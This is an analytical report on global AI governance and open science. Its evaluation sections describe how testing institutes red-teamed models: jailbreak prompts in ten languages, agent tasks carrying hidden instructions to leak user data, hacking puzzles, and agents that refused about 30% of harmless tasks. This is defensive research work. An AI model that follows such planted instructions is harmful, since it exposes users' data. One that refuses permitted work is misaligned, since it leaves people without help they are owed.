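CERN first made a formal agreement with Russian institutes in 1967, and the cooperation lasted through the rest of the Cold War. But CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. CERN (2023) announced that its Council had then decided to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus expire in 2024. Russian and Belarusian scientists could stay if they had an employer outside the two countries.

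About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the war in Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Around 90 of them found new affiliations in Europe or the United States. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million francs a year in Russian payments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment that Russia had planned to contribute.

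The Council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, because it is an international organisation with its own agreement. Existing work with Dubna can continue, but no new joint projects can begin. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, objects that the institute collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions. Hannes Jung, a German physicist, wants to keep the connection as a channel of communication.

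CERN's members could decide whom to work with. On the UN panel, by contrast, the Russian member took his seat despite Ukraine's objection. CERN is good evidence that willing states can build something together, but not that all 193 UN members could.

### What CERN publishes

CERN's treaty bars military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. In practice there are degrees of openness. The policy that CERN (2020) adopted for data from the Large Hadron Collider, its largest machine, has four levels:

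- Scientific papers are free for everyone to read.
- Teachers and students get simplified sets of data.
- Researchers elsewhere get data good enough for new studies, but the experiments aim only to begin releasing it within five years of the end of a run. The people who built the detectors therefore have the first chance to make discoveries.
- The raw data mostly stays inside, because it is too large and complex for outsiders to use. Even the experiments' own members have no general direct access to it.

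CERN also warns outside researchers that they will lack the "tacit knowledge" its teams have built up over decades. The laboratory delays some releases and withholds others, though few people would call it secretive. An open-science programme for AI could reasonably delay or withhold some releases too.

### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, is a stronger precedent for sharing data quickly. In February 1996 some 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories in the project should put their DNA sequences online every day, usually within 24 hours, and not seek patents on them. The previous American rule had allowed six months. Researchers normally share data only when they publish a paper, so some participants worried that early release would spread errors or deprive them of credit.

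According to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), the idea of daily release came from biologists who studied a small worm and had found that sharing unfinished data helped them catch mistakes and avoid duplicating work. The paper also describes how the rule prevailed. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Germany, France and Japan had policies that conflicted with daily release and had to make exceptions to stay in the project. Anyone could use the results, but the two funders had most of the power to set the terms.

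In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the whole human genome within three years. The public project, which had aimed to finish by 2005, moved its target to 2003 and promised a draft before then. Many observers attributed the change to Celera. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, but the public project continued, and by 2003 it had covered every gene in Celera's draft.

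Some genes were therefore available only from Celera for up to two years. Academics could view them for free and use them in non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute the data, and anyone who wanted to develop a product needed a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the same data would soon be free.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

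In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams used this episode to test whether restrictions on data slow later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been under Celera's terms for some time. For each gene, Williams counted scientific papers about its links to diseases and other traits, and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test.

By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But the public project had prioritized genes already known to matter in medicine, so Celera's may have been less promising from the start. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

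Williams addressed this problem more directly with two further tests. The first followed the same genes over time and showed that the number of papers about them rose in the first year after Celera's restrictions ended and stayed higher. The second compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with 635 that it reached in 2003. Earlier research did not predict which group a gene would be in, so this comes close to a natural experiment. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers, but the 2003 group still had fewer known links between genes and traits. The results are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing a loss of one year of research that nobody later made up.

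Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced follow-on research and product development by 20 to 30%. The study's totals of about 1,400 missing papers and 40 missing diagnostic tests come from the unadjusted comparison, where the gap is nearer 40%. The adjusted estimate would imply roughly 700 to 1,000 missing papers.

This is good evidence for Finlay's argument, especially because Celera's terms were fairly mild. Any academic who asked could see its data, and the restrictions still harmed research. But Williams measured the effect on research into genes that had already been sequenced, not whether Celera's arrival was good or bad overall. The prospect of selling data may have brought Celera into the race, and the competition may have made the open public project finish sooner. Williams suggests that a government could have had both faster sequencing and open data by paying Celera a lump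 sum to release its genes.

Finlay is right that openness helps people build on a discovery once it exists. A company spending billions on a frontier model would raise the separate question of whether a promise of openness would make companies less willing to pay for the discovery in the first place.

### Protein structures and AlphaFold

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and a protein's function depends heavily on its three-dimensional shape. Finding one shape by experiment can take years. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures, started with seven entries in 1971 and held 100,000 by 2014. Repeating all the experiments behind the archive would cost around $19 billion, according to an estimate in *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*.

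The Protein Data Bank grew partly because journals and funders came to require scientists to deposit their structures. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014) describes a campaign for deposition in the 1980s, including a petition signed by hundreds of scientists. Guidelines followed in 1989. In time, nearly all the relevant journals refused to publish a structure unless its authors had deposited it, and an American funding agency imposed the same condition on its grants in the early 1990s. Scientists did not have to deposit the underlying experimental data until 2008.

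Allegations also emerged that year that twelve published structures rested on fabricated data. Experts reviewed the whole archive and recommended checks that could identify the suspect entries. This illustrates Finlay's point that transparency makes progress verifiable. Climate models, which she also mentions, show the same advantage. Research centres in many countries run the same experiments and publish the output, so others can see where the models differ.

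The archive also made AlphaFold possible. Google DeepMind trained this AI system on the public structures to predict the shapes of other proteins. The company released the code for the second version, which outside scientists adapted to design new proteins and to study how proteins bind to one another. A free database now offers more than 214 million predicted structures, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*.

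Google DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which could also predict how proteins interact with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, and outsiders could use the system only through a website that limited them to ten predictions a day. They could not try it on newly invented drug-like molecules, although its ability to handle them was one of the paper's main claims. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code but did not receive it, according to *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter of protest by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues that Dunbrack also signed.

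After more than 500 people signed, the company promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024 for non-commercial use only. Academics had to apply for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run.

DeepMind had first defended the limits as a balance between research access and its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* article reproduced in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief seemed to suggest that biosecurity was also a reason, but DeepMind had never explicitly said so, according to an article in Undark.

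All the scientific data behind AlphaFold 3 was freely available, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. Public money and decades of compulsory sharing had produced most of what Google DeepMind needed, and nothing obliged the company to share in return. Open data can therefore widen the gap between those who have the computers and staff to use it and those who don't. A government that wants something in return would have to attach conditions when it provides the data or the money.

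### Four kinds of openness in AI

People who ask for open AI may want a developer to publish its findings, test methods, training data or model weights. These have very different consequences. A company can publish the results of its safety tests without releasing the model, or the reverse.

The UN panel's report has a table, shortened here, on how developers release models. The table does not cover findings or test methods.

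| Type of model | What is open | Outsiders' control | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | Maximum, but currently insufficient |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | The weights and some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development (rare) | The whole process | Maximum | Almost none |

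The third column rises gradually, but the fourth drops sharply when the weights are released. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. Withholding the training data after that does little more to prevent misuse, so the most important safety decision is whether to release the weights.

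The UN panel notes that nobody can revoke access to an open-weight model and that sensitive data can stay in the country that uses it, which makes these models attractive to governments outside the United States and China. If Anthropic's customers had been using a downloaded model on 12 June, the American order could not have switched it off. The panel also warns that open-weight models may become capable enough for attackers to threaten a country's infrastructure. The countries that gain the most independence by using these models may also be the least able to defend themselves against such attacks.

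A genome sequence presents this choice less sharply because, although it can be misused, it does not write computer code or carry out instructions. Neither the genome nor the protein archive is much help in deciding whether a company should release the weights of a frontier model. AlphaFold 2 is a better precedent and supports release, but it is a specialised scientific tool, which makes its release easier to justify.

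### What Finlay's proposal needs

Finlay wants progress to be "verifiable, credible, and worth defending". Verification requires developers and testers to publish their results, including the bad ones, and to describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. Independent testers also need access to the model, which a developer can give them under supervision, so no one has to publish the weights. Supervised access would have satisfied Dunbrack's request.

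Even test methods cannot be completely open. The panel reports that evaluators increasingly keep their questions private so that models do not train on them. Testers could still publish the test design and sample questions, and let a second institute run the private questions.

The infrastructure might resemble the Protein Data Bank, with a public archive where developers deposit test results in a common format and staff check them. Making companies use it would be harder. Biologists had to deposit their structures because they needed journals to publish their papers and agencies to renew their grants. AI companies need neither, and *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. Governments would have to impose the requirement, either by law or as a condition of buying the companies' products.

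### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Some researchers want governments to go further and build AI themselves. Europeans usually call this a "CERN for AI". Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea. The Commission has since compared several of its programmes to CERN, including AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres in different parts of Europe.

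Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, reply that none of this resembles CERN. In their view, CERN succeeded because a treaty secured its funding for decades, it took only public money, and it brought talented people together in one place before sending them home with new skills. Each member also has a scientist and a political delegate on CERN's Council. The Commission controls its own programmes, which spread money over many sites and calls for projects.

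The programme closest to building a frontier model in public is modest. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition in February to fund a single project. According to *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, from Portugal's science funding agency, FCT, the model must have at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and the winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's shared supercomputers for one year. FCT considers this comparable to the conditions in which companies build the most advanced models. That seems very optimistic, given how much of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

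A real CERN for AI might also be less open than its name implies. CERN can promise to publish its results partly because fundamental physics seldom has an immediate military or criminal use. A laboratory that trained frontier models could not make that promise so easily. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, proposes tiers of security and access in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, so that only some of the work would be open.

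It also would not be inclusive in Finlay's sense. Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU members and "like-minded countries" to make Europe less dependent on American technology. The Commission's planned expert forum on frontier AI has a similar purpose. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to bring together experts in “frontier AI”* (2026) lists European developers, investors, industrial companies and researchers as the forum's intended members.

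Countries elsewhere would need projects of their own. In August 2026, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* proposed "compute coalitions", in which groups of interested countries pool resources under a loose UN umbrella, without a new global regulator. This fits CERN's history better than a laboratory for all 193 member states would, since a coalition can start with whichever countries are willing. But much depends on who owns the computers. An essay in Tech Policy Press points out that the UN's plans for AI infrastructure rely on private investment, mostly from the companies that already dominate the industry. CERN's treaty allows it to accept gifts only if the donor's conditions are consistent with the organisation's purposes. A compute coalition would need at least that much protection before accepting money from a cloud company.

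## The safety reports and testing institutes she wants to connect

Finlay's first two proposals need no new laboratory or treaty, because most of the reports she wants to make coherent and the testing institutes she wants to link with the UN panel already exist. She describes these efforts as proceeding largely in isolation, but several experts work on two or three of the reports, and she contributed to one herself.

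### Who writes the reports

| Report | Who started it | Who writes it | Subject | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit | Yoshua Bengio and a team of more than 30 | Risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | A yearly assessment of the evidence |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore | More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff | Technical research on AI safety | A list of research priorities |
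| Global South AI Safety Report | Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | A project under Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate | How people in the global South use AI, and the harm it does there | A first edition, due before a 2027 summit |
| UN panel's report | UN General Assembly | The panel's 40 members | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | A yearly assessment and short briefs |

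The oldest of these is the International AI Safety Report, which Finlay calls the "UK-funded State of AI Safety report". Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesises existing research, as the UN panel does. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. Senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees then review a fuller draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The report lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on that list, although many researchers at American universities took part.

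Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before it came out. The UN panel had far less time and has a much broader scope. Bengio's team narrowed its report in 2026, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the previous edition had covered. The team now focuses on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, partly to complement the UN panel.

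The Singapore Consensus is about what researchers should study next. It came out of a meeting on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the organisers collected proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They then revised the text over several rounds of comments to find points of broad agreement.

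A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It sorts the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and helping society withstand failures and misuse. This edition made the last a separate area because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. One priority is to find ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can easily train it back in. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. For example, an agent should have no more access than it needs, and people should be able to interrupt it.

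The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. No Chinese company was at the Évian lunch. The writers think rivals can cooperate here because research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest and gives away little competitive advantage. That is plausible, but a list of research questions commits no company to anything. The writers acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Finlay emphasizes scientific consensus, but in those cases the knowledge already existed. Finlay and a colleague at PAI are both listed as contributors. She does not mention this in her essay.

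The Global South report is still a plan. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), a newsletter from an Indian research group, announced it in May, with a first edition due by the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, the network behind the report started at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 in response to the Global South's weak representation in AI safety work. Its researchers intend to classify harms specific to the region and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short.

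*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, gives a good reason for a separate report. Many safety proposals assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity and a strong press. A company's transparency report can be useful in a country with strong institutions because a journalist or regulator will act on it, but it may change nothing where those institutions are weak.

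### Duplication or a check

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Marivate is on the UN panel and PAI's board, and co-chairs the Global South report. Two other UN panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and a third, Leslie Teo, contributed to the Singapore Consensus. These projects have separate mandates and budgets, but the people behind them know one another's work well.

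That makes coordination easier, but a minister who reads the same warning in both the United Nations report and the International AI Safety Report should not treat it as two independent findings. The UN report cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which appears twice in its reference list under different numbers. Bengio's team had also used the phrase "evidence dilemma" five months before the UN panel did.

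Repetition is useful when different people check the evidence for themselves. A second team might have noticed that the UN panel's count of notable AI models did not match the source it cited. The division of labour between Bengio's two reports removes one such check, because the team that used to assess the evidence on bias and privacy no longer does so. Having several reports also means that if Britain stopped paying for the secretariat it funds, or governments underfunded the UN panel, the others would continue.

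This burdens experts, who have to write and review all these documents, and governments with few staff to read them. There are also high-level AI events to follow. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) lists the G20, the G7, the BRICS countries, UN agencies, think tanks and universities among the organisers of such events in recent years.

The coherence Finlay wants would help these readers if the teams used common definitions and each team briefly stated where it disagrees with the others. Merging the reports into a roadmap would be a mistake. The Global South report may be the most valuable check, because its editors aim to find what the existing frameworks miss.

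### The network and its missing members

The testing institutes have worked together since November 2024, when they held their first meeting in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They took their current name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, and Britain became coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology attributed the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

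The new name leaves out the word "safety". The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi warns that a shift from safety towards innovation could hurt countries in the global South, where bias and low digital literacy remain serious risks. But the new name accurately describes what the members have done together, because their joint exercises have mostly evaluated the testing methods themselves.

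The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting all 27 EU countries, they represent 35 of the UN's 193 member states. None is in Latin America or the Middle East, and only Kenya is in Africa. The Delhi centre's survey of existing and planned institutes also covers Brazil, China and India, which are outside the network. China's absence matters most for testing frontier models, because Chinese institutions produced about a third of the notable models in the UN panel's count for 2025. The forum for testing standards that Altman proposed at Évian would have overlapped with the network and had the same gap.

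### One model, three scores

The network's pilot exercise shows why institutes need to agree on methods. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. On one benchmark, a standard set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

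All three teams had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans had used the same eight. The teams then shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to two technical details: the limit on how much text the model could produce, and output parsing, which is how a program finds the final answer in the model's text. If a model works out that the answer is 42 but reaches the limit before writing it down, the program marks it wrong. It may do the same if the model writes "42 apples" and the program expects only a number.

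After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Someone who had seen only its original result would have thought the model got one problem in ten wrong, when the true figure was about one in 26.

The teams also disagreed on a test of reading comprehension, but this time nobody had made a mistake. Some of the questions had no answer in the text, to see whether the model would invent one. The score, called F1, combines precision (P), which falls when an answer includes wrong or unnecessary words, and recall (R), which falls when it leaves out words it should have included:

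F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the right answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "physicist Marie Curie". Two of its three words are in the right answer, so P is 2/3. It includes both words of the right answer, so R is 1, and F1 is 0.8. Extra words can therefore lower the score of a correct answer, and an instruction to be brief can raise a model's score without making its answers more accurate.

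The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent more time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The British score may be closer to what a casual user would see, so a hospital choosing software for busy staff might prefer that kind of test. The American score may be closer to what an expert could get from the model, and a regulator worried about skilled attackers would want a test like that.

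In July 2026 the network published its first guide to good practice, for outside organisations that evaluate AI. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to score answers the same way whenever they compare models. They may vary the instructions to find the best each model can do, but they should record every change. The guide is deliberately limited to automated tests that already exist. It leaves out how to build new ones, how to interpret results, and most work on AI agents and on attempts to break safeguards. It therefore covers how to measure in much more detail than what new things to measure, which is the half of Finlay's proposal where wider participation would matter most.

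Some speakers in Geneva later called for governments to recognise one another's test results. Governments would have to settle a lot first, as the pilot showed even with three friendly institutes testing a public model.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The network presented its next exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 responded to risky requests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A third AI model judged the answers, and then people who knew each language did too.

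The human annotators found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the researchers do not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The biggest problem was jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Privacy was an exception, with English doing worse than other languages. One model scored about 14% higher on privacy in its best language than in English.

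The AI judge's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. The judge often accepted harmful answers that began with a warning. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted this answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the user to go ahead.

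Sometimes the right answer depended on the country. Canada's institute was responsible for Cantonese, and its annotators judged the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. In Canada, the copyright had expired at the start of 2016, so there was nothing to infringe. A country that protects works for 70 years after the author's death could reasonably mark the same answer as a failure. Better software cannot remove such disagreements, and they are a strong argument for Finlay's view that more countries should help define the tests.

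### Agents, fraud and hacking

The next exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as sending messages or moving money. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, while others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's private data to a stranger.

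The larger of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Both did worse than in conversation. An agent could fail a task by doing something harmful, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore depends on competence as well as safety, and an agent can score poorly without doing anything harmful.

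People found these tasks hard to judge as well. Annotators disagreed about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. One AI judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They often disagreed about agents that began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted that as a failure, while some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks, so the results are too rough to rank models with similar scores.

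In a separate part of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two open-weight models sets of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set made the most difference. Small changes to the instructions had no significant effect, although different instructions may have changed scores by several points in the pilot's reading test. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a detail that had little effect in one test will have little effect in another.

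Chance also affected the scores. The models attempted each puzzle ten times, and on the easier set one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not others. Two institutes could use identical settings, run the same model once on each puzzle, and report different scores. More attempts made the results steadier, with little further gain after five.

### Who runs the models

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises and found no later exercise. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The United States did not take part in the test of agents.

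Kenya's role grew from one exercise to the next. In the language exercise, its researchers checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the next one, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and helped to analyse the hacking results. But Singapore ran the fraud tasks and provided the scoring method, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada, a wealthy country, running one either, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether either country had wanted a larger role.

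The AI judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, and Kenya had no control over the judges. The people most likely to notice the judges' errors therefore had little power to change the testing tools, though this does not prove that the division of work caused the errors.

Adan and colleagues also studied 12 evaluation projects about Africa, and found that researchers who led the design of a test were at most partly independent if someone else controlled the computers, money or access to the models. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. Their examples still show that some evaluations need few resources. One study by Sunbird AI in Uganda needed only about 20 hours of processor time. A South African team evaluated models with its university's hardware, some rented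 computing and volunteers, without outside funding. For work of this kind, an institute needs steady funding and the right to use a model more than it needs a large data centre.

### What a link to the UN panel would involve

Finlay does not explain what she means by linking the institutes' work with the UN panel. The two are already loosely linked, since panel members can cite anything the institutes publish. One panel member, Qinghua Lu of Australia, worked on both the language and the agent exercises.

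The panel could work more closely with the institutes by publishing a list of things that nobody has measured well. The institutes would choose some, agree on a method, run the tests and publish the results, which the panel would assess in its next report. The medical mistranslations in Tigrinya would be a good place to start. Doctors from Eritrea and Ethiopia could write the questions and judge the answers, and two institutes could run the same test and compare their scores. Neither country belongs to the network, so the UN panel, which has an Ethiopian member, would give them a way to take part.

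The panel's mandate leaves a little room for this. Its job is to synthesise existing research, as Fudan University notes in a guide to the UN process, so it could not run the tests itself. It also has to avoid giving advice. A list of gaps in the evidence does not count as advice, and the panel has already published one, but a ranked list of tests that governments ought to pay for would be closer to a recommendation. The panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, so governments could resolve the doubt by asking for a ranked list.

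Confidentiality is a harder problem because developers decide who can examine an unreleased or closed model and on what terms. The joint exercises largely avoided this, since all the models the network has named were open-weight and already public. If an institute tests an unreleased or closed model under an agreement with its developer, it may be unable to share the results with the panel's members. The panel could still publish the institute's conclusions, but readers would have to take them on trust, and Finlay wants science that others can check.

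Some details should stay secret even when the developer has no objection. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute favors openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold dangerous material, such as successful jailbreaks or questions about biological weapons. National security further limits what institutes can share. In September the White House tried to see new American models before Britain's institute could test them, even though Britain is a close ally. Washington seems very unlikely to let institutes send detailed results on cyberattacks to a UN panel with Chinese and Russian members. The United States also objects to any UN role in AI governance, which would make it hard for the network to agree to a formal link.

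These obstacles matter much less for tests of medical advice, translation, fraud and everyday reliability. Institutes can run many of these tests on public models and publish most of the questions. Countries outside the network also have the most to contribute to these tests. But if the panel only passed on their suggestions, the institutes with the computers would still decide which to use. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and be free to publish what it finds. Kenya could then run its fraud tasks itself, and repeat them when the next model came out.

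## The Geneva Dialogue and what followed

Governments could have taken up Finlay's proposals at the Geneva Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, less than a week after she published them. Her test was whether the meeting would produce a shared commitment to rigorous and inclusive scientific consensus-building, and it did not. Speakers drew on the UN panel's report throughout the session she led, and some called for new commitments. But governments negotiated no joint text, and the areas of agreement that the co-chairs later published do not mention scientific consensus.

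### Format and attendance

The president of the General Assembly had appointed two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, as co-chairs of the whole Dialogue. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, interprets the choice of two small countries as an effort to reduce the usual Western dominance of such meetings.

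The programme had a session on each of four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. In a closing plenary, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", ministers and others could reflect on the results, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

No government had to approve the summary that López and Tammsaar would write. This made the meeting easier to run, since governments had no need to block sentences they disliked, but it also meant the summary would not commit anyone to anything.

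Attendance figures differ. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives delegations from 163 countries. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives the same number in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, along with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. Finlay told her session that 170 countries were present and repeated that number in September.

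The two numbers probably count different things. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the German political foundation FES, describes around 4,000 participants from more than 170 countries, including academics, companies and civil society groups. A researcher whose government stayed away would add a country to the 170 but not to the 163, so 163 is the right figure for claims about governments. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives a third count of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. That count comes from a conversation with the co-chairs the day after the meeting and looks like an early estimate.

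At least 30 of the UN's 193 member states therefore sent no delegation. Still, the meeting brought in most of the 118 countries that the UN panel had described as missing from major discussions of AI governance. Even if every absent government was one of those 118, more than 80 of them came to Geneva. But attendance is the easiest part of inclusion to achieve, and it shows little about who influenced the result.

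### The session on safe and trustworthy AI

Finlay led her almost three-hour session with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science, innovation, technology and telecommunications. Panellists had about three minutes for each answer, and the moderator cut several of them off. Governments then took turns with companies, researchers and civil society groups at the lectern. Before leaving, participants wrote their main priority on a Post-it note for the two leaders to consider.

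Finlay asked for three actions over the following year, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. The first, which combined two proposals from her essay, was to strengthen the evidence by connecting the UN panel with the other safety reports and with the testing institutes. The second was to make the science more open, and she was more specific about this than in the essay. She wanted private companies to disclose more, and she wanted benchmarks, standards and outside evaluators to help interpret the disclosures.

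Her third proposed action, which was new, was to create a shared baseline of good practice, starting from existing human rights frameworks, and to measure the field against it at each Dialogue. The Global AI Progress Hub would be PAI's contribution. Setting a baseline goes further than gathering evidence because somebody has to decide what counts as good practice.

Bogantes Zamora said that the world "does not need more AI principles" but a common way to prove that people are following them. She linked this to the concentration of computing power, saying that the countries and companies with the most also have more influence over which risks and languages get tested and whose tests others accept.

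Her remedy was "minimal viable interoperability". Interoperability here means that countries keep different laws but can use one another's evidence. She wanted countries to make progress on five things before the 2027 Dialogue:

- shared terms
- risk classes that regulators can compare
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that countries can exchange
- evaluation methods that work in many languages

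Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later.

An adviser to the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry described the problem this is meant to solve. The same model may count as high-risk in one country, face light regulation in a second and need official registration in a third. If it fails dangerously in one of them, regulators elsewhere may not hear about the failure before it happens again. With a common format, a regulator in San José could send a report to one in Nairobi, who would understand what kind of system had failed and how badly.

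Even the first item on the list is difficult. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company that works in many countries, said the firm had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different laws and standards and had found it much harder than expected. For example, he said "transparency" means that a model must be explainable in a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but that a company must be able to provide evidence, such as system logs, in the EU's AI Act.

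Suppose a bank keeps complete logs of its lending system but cannot explain why the model refused a particular loan. On this account, the bank would meet the European requirement but fail the ISO one, even though a simple table of equivalents would list the two as a match. The account is simplified, since the AI Act covers logging and transparency in separate articles. But it supports Ahmed's main point that countries need to compare individual requirements instead of headings.

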